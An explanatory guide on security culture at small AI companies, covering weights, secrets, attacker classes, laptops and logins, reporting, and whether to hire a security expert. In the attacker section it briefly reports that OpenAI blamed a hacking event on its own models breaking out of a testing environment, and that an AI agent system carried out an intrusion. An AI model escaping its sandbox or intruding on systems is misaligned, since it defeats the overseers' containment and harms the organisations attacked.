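# Building a security culture at an early-stage AI company: hiring a security expert or relying on existing staff

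## What a young AI company has to protect, and what security culture means

Security culture is the shared habits and expectations that shape how people in an organisation handle security when nobody is checking. Every company has one, even if nobody there has thought about it. It matters more than usual at an AI company of 5 to 100 people, which may have assets worth millions and nobody whose job is to protect them. Its founders have to choose who will start good habits and maintain them: existing engineers and operations staff, a newly hired security expert, or part-time outside help. The choice depends a good deal on what the company has and who might want it.

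### What there is to steal

The asset unique to AI companies is the trained model. It consists of weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Nova DasSarma, then lead systems architect at the AI company Anthropic, said on the podcast of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2022 that a couple of gigabytes of weights can cost millions to produce. A memory stick can hold many times that much data. The largest models have since grown far bigger, though a startup's specialised model often has not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief can also use the file immediately, without doing any research of their own.

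DasSarma could not think of a case of model theft when her interviewer asked for one, but cases have since been reported. By mid-2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had worked on several extortion cases in which attackers took proprietary models, source code and prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). In one, a group stole drug research and a model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both.

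Code and know-how are harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe research insights as scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. Rivals want these insights because they save computing power. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Using a stolen method requires machines, data and engineers, but a thief without those can sell it.

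Training data costs money to collect and label, an expense a competitor would like to avoid. Some of it also describes real people, which gives extortionists more leverage. Mercor, a three-year-old startup valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. According to The Next Web (2026), which drew on court filings and the hackers' own claims, the stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, possibly with the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The hackers had reason to exaggerate, and Mercor had not confirmed the full scope.

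Mercor also held confidential material from the labs it worked for. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, and OpenAI began to investigate whether its proprietary training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. A partner's secrets may be the riskiest data a small supplier stores, because other labs may want them more than anything the supplier owns, and a leak can end a contract the supplier needs to pay its staff.

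In the narrower technical sense, a secret is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. An AI startup soon has dozens, for the cloud accounts where it rents graphics processors, the services that sell it access to large models, and the sites that store its code. Thieves use them to reach the company's other assets, and also sell the access itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for credentials to language models. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day at some victims, and that at some the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. At $100,000 a day, a startup with $1 million in the bank would run out of money in ten days.

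Customers give a young AI company their data and often their secrets. Braintrust, which makes tools for evaluating AI systems, stored its customers' keys to model providers. After a breach, it had to tell customers to replace those keys, and three customers besides the one known victim saw suspicious spikes in usage, SecurityWeek reported. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company founded in 2022, lost customers' billing details, secrets and datasets in two breaches in October 2026. One of its customers, the software company Notion, cut the connection and switched off a product feature. An attacker may also target a small company mainly to get into a bigger one. The breach at Vercel, a large supplier of developer tools, began with an outside AI product called Context.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users' data* (2026).

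### Who might try

The RAND researchers sort attackers into five classes by the resources they put into a single operation, using a scheme from an earlier RAND report on model weights.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Who this includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
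| Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | up to $1 million | criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| Leading state groups, routine work | 100 | a year | up to $10 million | many intelligence agencies |
| Top states, highest priorities | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion | the most capable nations |

Opportunists mostly do not choose the company. They look for any exposed key or out-of-date server and take what turns up.

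Criminals want money, and besides theft they use ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays.

Insiders have far fewer resources than a crime syndicate, but they start with access. RAND groups the two together because a robust defence against either costs about the same. In a 2025 lawsuit, the data-labelling company Scale AI alleged that a departing executive downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with his new employer, Mercor (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025).

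States want AI capabilities for themselves or for their industries. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones, probably with their government's knowledge. This involves mass querying rather than stealing weights, and the targets were the leading labs. A state is unlikely to prioritise a ten-person startup unless the startup works for such a lab, but it may still find the startup's machines useful. Google, for example, suspects one China-linked group of running AI models inside other organisations' cloud accounts to hide its prompts.

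The budgets in the table may already be too high. SiliconANGLE also describes a criminal who used AI agents inside a victim's cloud to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI said the intruder was its own models, which had broken out of a testing environment (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

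DasSarma thought social attacks work most often. For example, an attacker befriends someone from the company at a party, gets into the building and plugs in a USB stick. The person they befriend doesn't need much access, and could be an operations employee or a guard whose phone is on the office wifi. This is one reason security can't be left to the engineers alone.

A threat model is a written account of what a company protects, from whom, and how an attack could succeed. To write even a short one, a small company must decide which attackers to defend against, since it can't hold off all five classes.

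### Why research work is hard to secure

Many AI researchers experiment in notebooks, which are documents that mix text with live code and run piece by piece. Pasting an access key into a notebook lets a researcher start an experiment in seconds, but every copy of the file then contains the key. The server behind a notebook runs any commands it receives, so if someone leaves it open to the internet without a password, strangers can run their own code on a computer inside the company.

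Everybody also trains models on a shared cluster of machines. Colleagues reuse each other's datasets and half-trained models, so it is easiest to let everyone read everything. But this violates least privilege, the principle of giving each person and program only the access that its work needs, and one stolen login can then expose every model the company has. Employees also accumulate logins for different services. With single sign-on, one centrally managed login for all of a company's services, an administrator can shut out a departing employee in one step. If employees signed up for each tool separately, the team has to remember and close every account.

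Using outside packages is probably the hardest habit to change, because nobody builds AI software without them. Installing one usually brings in others that the researcher has never heard of, and their code runs with the researcher's access. The Mercor breach came through LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to model providers. TechRepublic reported that attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The same group has since planted malicious code in places where AI coding assistants get software, and its credential stealer hides in folders that those assistants read.

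Running code written by a model adds another risk. DasSarma complained in 2022 that a common industry test did this with poor sandboxing, meaning that too little separated the untrusted program from the rest of the system. Much research also happens in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues, where a stranger can read a screen or steal a laptop.

The tools reflect an academic tradition of openness, in which researchers publish their methods so that others can repeat them. DasSarma expected that culture to be very hard to change. She thought the field would become more guarded "by replacement rather than convincing people", as companies took over the expensive work. If she was right, each person a startup hires straight from a university laboratory brings in the habit of openness.

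Some of these shortcuts are reasonable. DasSarma said that the more attacks a system has to withstand, the harder it becomes to iterate fast and collaborate. A five-person company that insisted on perfect security would never train anything. But some shortcuts turn into security debt, meaning insecure design choices that get harder to fix the longer they stay in place. For example, five people who share one administrator account can separate their access in an afternoon, but the same change may take weeks once there are fifty people and two years of programs that depend on the account.

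### What security culture looks like

*Cyber security culture principles*, from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines security culture as a "collective understanding of what is normal and valued in the workplace" with respect to security. Tetelman and Sarma (2023) say more simply that culture determines how things get done, in *What Does it Mean to Build a Proactive Security Culture*, a conference talk about their work at the financial company Chime. Both definitions point to observable behaviour.

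Suppose an engineer notices that a notebook she made public two months ago contains a key to the company's cloud account. At one company, she remembers the chief technology officer mocking the last person who admitted a similar mistake, so she deletes the notebook and tells no one. The key still works, an old copy of the file is still online, and nobody checks whether a stranger has used the key.

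At another company, she reports the key in the channel people use for security problems. Within minutes, a colleague cancels it, issues a new one and searches the logs for unusual activity. On Monday they work out how the key got into the notebook and set up a check to catch the next one. Her manager thanks her for reporting it.

The engineer made the same mistake in both places and may be equally skilled in both, but she expected different consequences for telling someone. Tetelman and Sarma similarly write that people who trust the security team will "come clean" when something goes wrong. In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, an NCSC post, Kate R asks security professionals whether their colleagues trust them to help at such moments. NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025) adds that leaders shape the culture partly by behaving securely themselves.

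This advice rests more on the judgement of experienced people than on measurement. Tetelman and Sarma do suggest counting things such as the security reviews a team asks for over time and the vulnerabilities it fixes, but at a company of ten those numbers would be too small to mean much. How soon people tell someone else about a problem they notice is probably a better sign.

Both imaginary companies could have the same written policy on reporting incidents immediately, signed by the engineer, and still have different cultures. Passing an audit is also different from having a security culture. Business customers often demand a SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls, or send a security questionnaire that a supplier must answer before they buy. These make a company write down who has access to what, and they bring in sales. But an auditor may never learn about the first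 company's deleted notebook, and the second company may lose the customer if it has nothing in writing. DasSarma worked with banks earlier in her career and found that many people there cared more about profit than about security beyond compliance. A startup short of cash faces the same temptation. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* acknowledges a related temptation to let security slip when everything is going well.

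### Three ways to staff it

A company can leave security to generalist staff, the engineers, researchers and operations people who do security tasks alongside another main job. One of them may act as security lead, the person responsible for the company's security work, whether full-time or not. DasSarma had a shared role in 2022, when she was responsible for both Anthropic's computer security and the engineering of its computing systems. As a company grows, it may add security champions, members of ordinary teams who also promote security within them.

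The company can instead hire an expert as its first security hire, meaning its first employee to work full-time on security. At a small company, this person usually configures systems as well as giving advice. The role differs from that of a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of security at a larger firm.

The remaining option is to buy help. A fractional CISO is an outside security leader who works for the company part-time under contract, and consultants and software can take on narrower jobs. NCSC's *Cyber Security Board Toolkit* states that accountability for cyber risk stays with the board even when a company outsources the work.

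Companies can combine these arrangements and often move from one to another. An operations manager might run security for a year with a fractional CISO on call, then hand over to a full-time expert and stay on as a champion. Even after a company hires an expert, other staff still have security work to do. Tetelman and Sarma assumed a ratio of about one security engineer to 150 engineers, and told their fellow specialists that other people do almost all security work. A first hire at a company of thirty would have far fewer people to cover, but would still depend on them to notice and report problems such as a leaked key.

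## Security habits to set in the first months

A company of ten can set up most of its basic protection within a few weeks. People who disagree about whether to hire a security expert mostly recommend the same first measures. In *Lean Security For Early Stage Startups*, Naya Moss suggests starting security work as early as the fifth employee. Moss thinks the first 10 to 20 hires typically set a company's culture, but every startup Moss had worked at waited until it had at least 50 people, and some until they had more than 200.

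### Laptops and logins

The company should buy every work laptop and enrol it in device-management software, which lets one person apply the same settings to all of them. Those settings turn on disk encryption, install updates automatically and lock the screen after a few idle minutes. Encryption scrambles everything on the disk, so someone who steals a locked laptop can read little of the data. It doesn't protect against malicious software that runs while the owner is logged in, which is one reason to keep updates automatic.

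DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that issuing hardware the organisation controls was among the most useful things it could do. She preferred a single type of machine, because a flaw in Windows can't hurt a company that only has Macs. Work laptops also keep personal activity separate from company systems. In her example, someone orders a plush toy online and the seller sends a Word file containing malicious code. If the buyer opens it on a personal computer, the attacker still has to find a way into the company. She also recommended ad blockers, since advertising networks are an easy way to get malicious code onto otherwise safe websites.

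Single sign-on gives attackers one especially valuable login to target, so that login needs strong protection. Many people confirm a login with a six-digit code from their phone, but a phisher can steal the code with a fake login page. The victim types in the password and code, and the phisher's software enters both on the real site within seconds. A hardware key, a small device that plugs into the laptop, prevents this. When the employee touches it, the key produces a cryptographic response tied to the web address the browser is visiting, so the real site won't accept a response produced on a fake page.

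According to *Level Up Your Startup Security* by RunReveal, which sells security software but not physical security keys, no amount of training can make up for how easily even experienced security professionals fall for phishing. RunReveal adds that most single sign-on providers accept the fingerprint and face readers built into laptops and phones as well as physical keys, so a startup can use those readers until its keys arrive. DasSarma advised registering two keys per person, one for the keyring and one to leave somewhere safe, because people worry about losing their only one.

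Many offices used to let anyone on their network open a shared drive or an internal tool without logging in again, including an intruder who had found a free network socket. The alternative is to check identity at every step, wherever the person is sitting. DasSarma credited Google with developing this approach, called BeyondCorp. At an AI startup, even a notebook server that only colleagues use should verify the identity of anyone connecting. The *Issue Brief* on basic security from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, still recommends network controls, but only together with checks on the person and the device.

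For services that don't support single sign-on, or charge extra for it, a password manager creates and remembers a different random password for each site, so a thief who steals one company's password list can't use it to log in elsewhere. DasSarma said the best password manager is the one people use, and considered the one built into a browser a good start. A company should still pick one for everybody, and Moss warns against making it look optional. Buying the tool isn't enough. DasSarma recalled that in the hack of Okta, which sells login services, an Excel file contained the password to a password manager.

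### Secrets, weights and data

Researchers can keep keys out of their code by using a secret store, a protected service that supplies keys to approved programs when they run. The code then contains only each key's name. A scanner checks each code change and blocks it if it contains text that looks like a key. If a key gets through anyway, someone has to cancel it. Deleting the file isn't enough, because code-hosting sites keep old versions.

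RunReveal believes intruders most often get into companies' systems through badly managed keys, especially keys to Amazon's cloud, though this is a practitioner's impression rather than a count. RunReveal recommends a firm rule against keeping keys to live systems on developers' laptops. The Frontier Model Forum advises against permanent credentials altogether. A key that expires after an hour is of little use to a thief who finds it a week later. If a supplier offers only permanent keys, a spending cap on the account at least limits the bill if one is stolen.

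For weights, the simplest form of least privilege is a separate storage area that only the training jobs and two or three people can open. Customer data and partners' secrets should also have their own areas. Someone who steals a researcher's login then gets that researcher's experiments, not everything the company owns. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends encrypting weights wherever they are stored, including in backups.

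Old checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are easy to forget. DasSarma suggested encrypting them and moving them to cold storage, a class of cloud storage that takes several hours to return a file. The company can then set an alarm for any unannounced request to restore one. She also suggested watching for unusual access to files. If every employee is in San Francisco and somebody opens a file from Omaha, a colleague should find out why.

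Researchers will look for ways around these limits if they have to wait a day for a dataset. A sensible compromise is to leave small experiments without customer data open to everyone, and restrict the few things whose loss would seriously harm the company.

### Joining, leaving and reporting problems

A checklist for new employees and another for leavers can each fit on a page. RunReveal's standard is that every laptop has encryption and automatic updates, that people lose access when they leave, and that the company can do both quickly and without mistakes. Moss recommends a simple spreadsheet listing each device's model, purchase date and current user. The leavers' checklist should also include changing any shared passwords the person knew. These steps protect against resentful former employees and strangers who find unused accounts.

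The company also needs an address for reporting problems. RunReveal suggests one with a memorable name for staff and a separate "security@" address for outsiders who find a flaw. Whoever reads the messages has to accept interruptions and false alarms. RunReveal calls a well-meant false alarm the best possible outcome, because somebody was paying attention and nothing was wrong. Over time, people may also report online harassment or stalking, and the company should take these reports as a sign of trust.

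An outside tip can reveal what a company's own staff have missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that reached Anthropic in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and were using them outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of receiving the tip. A ten-person company can't watch its systems as closely as Anthropic does, so it has even more reason to make reporting easy.

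The incident plan covers what happens after a serious report. RunReveal proposes four questions:

- At what point does the company call for outside help, and whom does it call?
- How will the response work, including outside office hours?
- Who tells staff and customers, and what do they tell them?
- Does the law require the company to report the incident?

A lawyer should work out in advance whom the company must notify of a breach and how quickly. Under European data-protection law, for example, a company may have only 72 hours to notify a regulator after it discovers a breach of personal data. The incident plan should also list who can cancel keys and lock accounts. Somebody should keep a printed copy, since an incident may shut everyone out of the shared drive.

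Holloway's *Minimum Viable Security*, part of an online book for young companies, puts this plan first, followed by educating the team, writing policies and adding technical controls. Its reasoning is that an incident can happen at any time, while a team can easily get lost among the thousands of possible controls. RunReveal stresses setting up strong logins early because they become harder to introduce later. A small company can do both by writing the plan in an afternoon and starting on the logins the next morning.

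### Costs at ten people and at a hundred

The costs in this table are rough estimates, and prices vary by supplier.

| Measure | Cost for ten people | Main annoyance | Why it is harder at 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managed laptops | $600–1,200 a year for software, plus the machines | people can't install whatever they like | someone has to collect and reset many kinds of machine |
| Single sign-on with two hardware keys each | $600 for keys, plus extra fees at some services | touching a key to log in | staff have separate accounts at dozens of services |
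| Identity checks at every step | a few days of engineering | more logins | old internal tools treat anyone on the network as a colleague |
| Password manager | $500–1,000 a year | an hour to move passwords over | years of reused and shared passwords |
| Secret store and scanner | a few days of engineering; free tools exist | false alarms that hold up work | replacing an old key may break many programs |
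| Least privilege | a day or two, then minutes per request | waiting for access | nobody remembers who needs what |
| Joining and leaving checklists | about an hour per person | very little | former employees have accounts nobody knows about |
| Reporting address | almost nothing | interruptions | staff may have learned to keep quiet |
| Incident plan | an afternoon | an occasional rehearsal | more systems, customers and laws to cover |

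Apart from laptops and any extra fees for single sign-on, the cash cost is less than $3,000 in the first year. The engineers' time costs more. Moss adds that supporting both Windows and Mac machines can be very expensive for a company that wants to pass audits, because it needs someone who can manage both.

Anthropic's recent experience gives some idea of how disruptive it is to catch up on security work late. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, from early April 2026, the company prioritised security over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Staff cut the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old shared services. Most teams had met their targets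 by early summer.

If each of those engineers spent only two months on it, the total was 25 years of work. Anthropic is far larger than a startup, and some of the work dealt with new dangers such as AI agents operating inside the company, so starting earlier would have avoided only part of that work.

### Anthropic in 2022 and now

When DasSarma gave her interview in March 2022, Anthropic was a year or two old and already used company devices, single sign-on and identity checks instead of relying on a trusted network. Remote work had pushed it in that direction, because the company started during the pandemic and employees working from home had no office network to trust. DasSarma saw this as an advantage, though she expected physical security to become more important and thought the company might one day have to restrict remote work.

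Anthropic was much smaller then and has since added many layers of security. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and employees' devices run only company-approved software. People with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject stolen logins used from outside approved network locations, so location matters again, but as an extra check on top of identity.

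Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee gets access to model weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and the permission expires automatically. A company of ten can do something similar by handling requests and approvals in chat and setting a calendar reminder to revoke access, although this is less reliable than automatic expiry because people forget reminders.

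Limits on how fast data can leave secure systems suit a small company less well. Anthropic uses them so that copying several terabytes of weights would take long enough for someone to notice, but a startup's specialised model may be small enough to be copied unnoticed under most limits. Even Anthropic's full set of controls is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and less capable insiders, and the company says it does not cover the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers.

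DasSarma's expectation about physical restrictions is partly coming true. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By 19 October, according to its safety roadmap, it had built prototype isolated environments to test how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in them soon. It had also added goals for physical security at its data centres. The roadmap describes security as a matter of the weakest link, which means getting many small things right, and a startup can apply that idea without buying anything.

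### Apollo Research's three levels of privacy

Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, so it handles other companies' secrets. While it was, in its own words, "an early-stage organization", it published a policy covering who may know about a piece of research, which is a separate question from how to secure laptops and logins.

Every project at Apollo Research has one of three access levels. Anyone may see a Public project. All employees may see a Private one, along with selected outsiders if necessary. Only chosen individuals, inside or outside the organisation, may see a Secret one. New projects start as Secret, and anyone who wants to make one more open has to justify it. The director decides after consulting the person who proposed the project and sometimes a member of the security team. Everyone with access to a project knows its level, so they know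 who they can discuss it with.

The policy also limits what people learn while they work. Apollo proposed building internal software that hides the details of the models it tests, so a researcher would see "model 1" instead of the name of the lab that made it. The researcher could still run the tests, but someone who stole their notes would have trouble working out whose model they describe.

Starting with secrecy makes sense because, as Apollo notes, publication is nearly impossible to reverse. Apollo planned to widen access in small steps as a project developed, and to actively try to publish whatever it judged safe. The drawback is that colleagues can't help with work they don't know about, and may repeat it. Leaving each decision to the director is quick at ten people but could cause delays at fifty. Apollo keeps its technical security practices private and hasn't published results for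 this policy, so the policy is useful to others only as a worked example. It suits a startup that holds partners' secrets, as Mercor did. A company that mostly fine-tunes public models could begin with Private and save Secret for a few projects.

### How a measure becomes a habit

If a security rule depends on employees remembering it every day, someone will eventually forget it when they're busy. A secure default does the safe thing unless someone deliberately changes it. For example, new storage areas can start out closed to the internet, and new code projects can start with the scanner switched on. People will mostly keep these settings because changing them takes effort. But the default also has to let them get their work done. If the secret store takes twenty minutes to supply a key, someone will soon share one in chat.

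NCSC published its security culture principles in June 2025 for small, medium and large organisations. They describe a healthy culture but don't prescribe steps for building one. For the basics, NCSC refers smaller organisations to its Small Business Guide. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sets out how to build cyber safe cultures* gives the example of an unwritten rule under which people take confidential files home on a USB stick. If they do this because they feel pressure to work at weekends, managers have to deal with that pressure as well as telling them to stop. Similarly, a company should offer a replacement before it blocks an outside tool that people rely on.

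Employees learn which rules are serious by watching the founders. If the chief executive gets an exemption from hardware keys because they are annoying, everyone else will conclude that important people don't need them. Founders are also the most dangerous people to exempt, because they often have access to everything. The NCSC's approach includes people from across the business in writing the rules, which is easy in a small company. Keeping rules separate from advice also helps, because mixing them makes the rules look negotiable. For example, "Never put customer data on a personal laptop" is a rule, while "consider a privacy screen on trains" is advice.

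Blameless reporting protects people who admit an innocent mistake, but NCSC points out in its training for boards that "no blame" doesn't mean no accountability. If an engineer keeps deliberately switching off the scanner after a colleague has explained why it matters, a manager should deal with it. RunReveal also suggests celebrating fixes by announcing how they help customers, for instance by making their data safer, and thanking everyone who helped.

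Finally, each measure needs a named owner. RunReveal supports the slogan that security is everyone's job, but says it must come with clear instructions. Otherwise, ten people can each assume that someone else closed a former colleague's account. The operations manager might own the two checklists and an engineer the secret store, with a security lead checking that the work gets done. Each owner needs a deputy, because incidents also happen during holidays. Founders can assign the leaver's checklist this week, but NCSC's board training describes culture as a gradual outcome of the right behaviour, so they can't simply announce a security culture.

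### A new employee's first day

Suppose Daniel, a research engineer straight from a university lab, joins a startup as its eleventh employee. The operations manager has ordered his laptop through the company's business account, so it enrols in device management when he first switches it on. Encryption and automatic updates start without any action from him. He registers two hardware keys and keeps one on his keyring and the other in a drawer at home. He then uses single sign-on to access his email, chat and code. Two small suppliers don't support it, so he gets their passwords from the password manager.

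At eleven, one of the founders spends half an hour explaining to Daniel what the company protects and who might want it. She tells him about the time she emailed a customer's file to the wrong person, and what happened after she reported it. Daniel sends a test message to the internal security address. An engineer answers a few minutes later, so he knows someone reads it.

In the afternoon he runs his first experiment on a public dataset, which every employee can use. His account can't open the company's best model. A partner's system appears in his project as "model 1", which is all he needs to know to test it. When he needs a customer's dataset, he asks in a chat channel and explains why. A colleague approves access for two weeks.

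At four o'clock he pastes a model provider's key into a notebook, as everyone did at his university. The scanner blocks the upload and shows him how to fetch the key from the secret store. Daniel isn't sure whether an earlier version of the notebook went online with the key in it, so he writes to the security address again. The engineer cancels the key, issues a new one and thanks him. She also adds the line that fetches the key to the company's notebook template, so new employees won't have to paste it in.

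All this takes about two hours of Daniel's day, including the half hour with the founder. When he leaves two years later, the operations manager disables his single sign-on account during his last meeting, collects the laptop and both keys, and changes the two supplier passwords he knew.

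## The case for leaving security with existing staff

Most supporters of this position accept that a company will eventually need security experts, but they argue that the people who build and run its systems should do the security work first and keep doing much of it after an expert arrives. Rami McCarthy makes this argument in *The First Security Hire Rule of Thumb* (2024), a post on his site ramimac.me that draws on his conversations with founders and first security hires.

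### Who should own the work

Security tasks may first come up when a customer asks how the company stores its data. If nobody is doing such work yet, McCarthy thinks the best response is to give the engineering team the authority and responsibility to do it. Engineers can then weigh security tasks against everything else they have to build, and they come to see security as part of doing their job well.

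If the startup instead leaves security until it can hire someone to do all of it, McCarthy says this creates an accountability problem. An engineer who builds an internal tool without a login has made a security decision that somebody else has to answer for, so the engineer has little reason to decide differently next time. As the company adds engineers, they make more of these decisions than one specialist can check. This is probably what McCarthy means when he warns that the imbalance can limit how far engineering can grow.

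He also doubts that the first security hire could fix this, because that person can nudge a company's culture but not remake it. If Moss is right that the first 10 to 20 employees set the culture, a security engineer who joins as employee 25 would be badly outnumbered by the people who set it.

Security specialists are also expensive and hard to find, and interviewing them takes up founders' time. If delegating to existing staff would ease the burden, McCarthy would start there and hire only when security has become an unavoidable distraction from growing the business.

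McCarthy says his advice best fits startups that sell online software and run it in the cloud, and that he is less confident about others. A company that fine-tunes public models and sells access through a website is close to that description, but one that trains its own valuable weights or holds a large lab's secrets is further from it.

### The sin-eater

McCarthy calls a security hire a "sin-eater" when colleagues treat the job as a place to bury their concerns. The term comes from an old funeral custom of Wales and the English border counties, in which a person ate a meal beside a corpse to take on the dead person's sins. McCarthy writes that bad engineering teams welcome a reason to ignore their debts.

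For example, a researcher leaves customer data in an open storage area, mentions it to the new security engineer and considers the matter closed. The engineer adds it to a list of sixty other problems, and the storage area stays open. She can't change the researcher's project herself, but her manager will blame her if the data leaks.

McCarthy answers that the hire should take on security responsibilities while the whole business still owns the risk. In the example, the researcher's team would have to close the storage area by an agreed date, or a founder would have to say openly that the company accepts the risk.

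Generalists can also end up taking the blame for security failures. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, codinmath's question *I'm now responsible of the security of a scaleup* described becoming "responsible" for security at a company of 30 while still building features. The company had huge clients and couldn't yet afford an expert. One commenter called him the "security scapegoat" and told him to make sure responsibility for failures stayed with management, which controlled the money. An anonymous thread is weak evidence, but the story is plausible. Leaving security with existing staff doesn't remove the risk of scapegoating if the company holds an engineer responsible without giving them the time or authority to fix anything.

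CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives chief executives similar advice in its *Cyber Guidance for Small Businesses*: "Culture cannot be delegated." When a company introduces a second login step, for instance, CISA wants the chief executive to announce it and personally follow up with anyone who hasn't switched it on.

### What a useful hire needs

McCarthy also cites five guidelines from Ryan McGeehan, who writes guides to startup security. They describe a company that is ready to get value from a security hire:

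- It means to hire a team, not one person.
- Its staff already keep track of tasks in an organised way.
- Security has clear partners elsewhere in the company.
- There is a budget to support a security employee.
- Staff have begun to organise security responsibilities among themselves.

According to McCarthy, a company that thinks it needs only one security person may still be able to handle the fundamentals without them. Task tracking reduces friction because a specialist who asks for twelve fixes needs a way to see a month later that nine have happened. The specialist's partners include whoever runs IT. If nobody does, that job will fall to the security hire, and an expensive specialist will spend the week setting up laptops. The budget has to cover running costs as well as a salary.

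Existing staff have to do most of this preparation. A company that hires an expert before doing it would waste a good part of the expert's time, and once the preparation is done, the company may manage without an expert for a while longer. These are the judgements of two experienced people, though, and someone who favours hiring early could reply that a good first hire would set up the task tracking and find the partners.

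A company nearly always has someone doing security work before it hires a specialist. In *10 Things Your First Security Hire Shouldn't Do* (2024), McCarthy tells new security engineers that this person may be the chief technology officer, an infrastructure engineer or someone in IT, and warns them not to shut that person out.

### Dividing the work at a small company

If existing staff handle security, one named person needs to be responsible for it. CISA calls this person the Security Program Manager and says they don't have to be a security expert, or even an IT professional. The manager makes sure everyone gets training, writes the incident plan, and runs a practice incident every quarter.

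Holloway's *Which First Security Role Should You Hire?* (2023) argues that training an insider for the role makes sense, because much of the early work consists of writing policies, introducing basic controls and answering customers' questions, and an insider already knows the systems and the people. But the move leaves a gap in the person's old team. Holloway also advises founders to interview internal candidates properly, since an enthusiastic candidate may not be able to do the job, and to pay them well, since other companies will want them once they are trained.

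Security champions extend the owner's reach. *Your Startup Doesn't Need a Security Team. It Needs a Security Champion* describes a financial technology startup that had eight engineers in 2017. Its champion was a backend developer who already worried about what users might type into the product. During design discussions he asked where data came from, and he pointed out passwords colleagues had left in code. The company set aside a few hours a week for this and held half-hour lessons using its own code. If the champion said a feature needed a security review before release, it got one. As the company grew, it appointed a champion in each team, and the champions met monthly to compare notes.

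A rota makes it clear who handles incoming security problems. GitHub (2017) described giving one person each day sole charge of the flaws that outside researchers reported. That person kept each report until it was resolved, and their colleagues could stop checking the inbox. GitHub was a large company, but small ones can run rotas too. At 37signals, a software company, all eight programmers took turns on call for customer problems, changing about every two weeks. A startup could add security reports and scanner alerts to a rota like that. PostHog, which makes tools for software developers, describes its current system in *Security & Privacy*. Each product team receives a weekly list of the vulnerabilities in its own code, and by default the engineer on support duty fixes them. PostHog also has a security team that its engineers can ask for help.

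Once a month, the security owner should tell the founders what has improved and what is stuck. CISA recommends reporting at least that often, and more often at the start. It also suggests goals that a non-expert can measure, such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date software or working backups. The monthly meeting is a good time for a founder to accept a risk or pay to remove it, so that the security owner isn't blamed for risks that others chose to accept.

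Some security questions will be too hard for anyone on staff. The financial startup paid an outside adviser for a few hours a month. Luca Carettoni, a security specialist quoted by the access-control software vendor Teleport, advises startups without a suitable in-house reviewer to get outside help with system design, even if it's very brief. The best time for this help is before anyone writes the code.

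At a company of twelve, the security owner might need four hours a week, two champions two hours each, and the person on the rota two hours. These are only guesses, but they add up to ten hours, a quarter of a full-time job. The company also gets four people who know enough to notice a problem, which one quarter-time specialist couldn't provide.

### Two years at Recurve

Recurve, which handles electricity meter data, has published an unusually detailed account of this arrangement. Its customers are utilities, which sent long security questionnaires before signing contracts. By about 2020, the team could no longer improvise its security work, but the company was too small for a full-time security engineer. It made one of its engineers, Marc Paré, security lead, and he kept the role for two years.

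Paré focused on getting colleagues to know and care about security, because there was too much for one person to cover. He reasoned that data scientists would download customer data to their own machines without hesitation if they weren't convinced it needed care. He thought the biggest benefit of his role may have been awareness, since someone was always asking questions and answering in the security chat channel.

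Paré treated his security projects as products, with his colleagues as the users. For example, engineers were configuring cloud accounts by hand, which was slow and had left the permissions disorganized. Paré introduced Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems from a written description. He presented it as a way to make setting up new customers less tedious, and engineers adopted it much faster than they would have adopted a pure security measure. He also tried to find someone else to maintain each tool he built.

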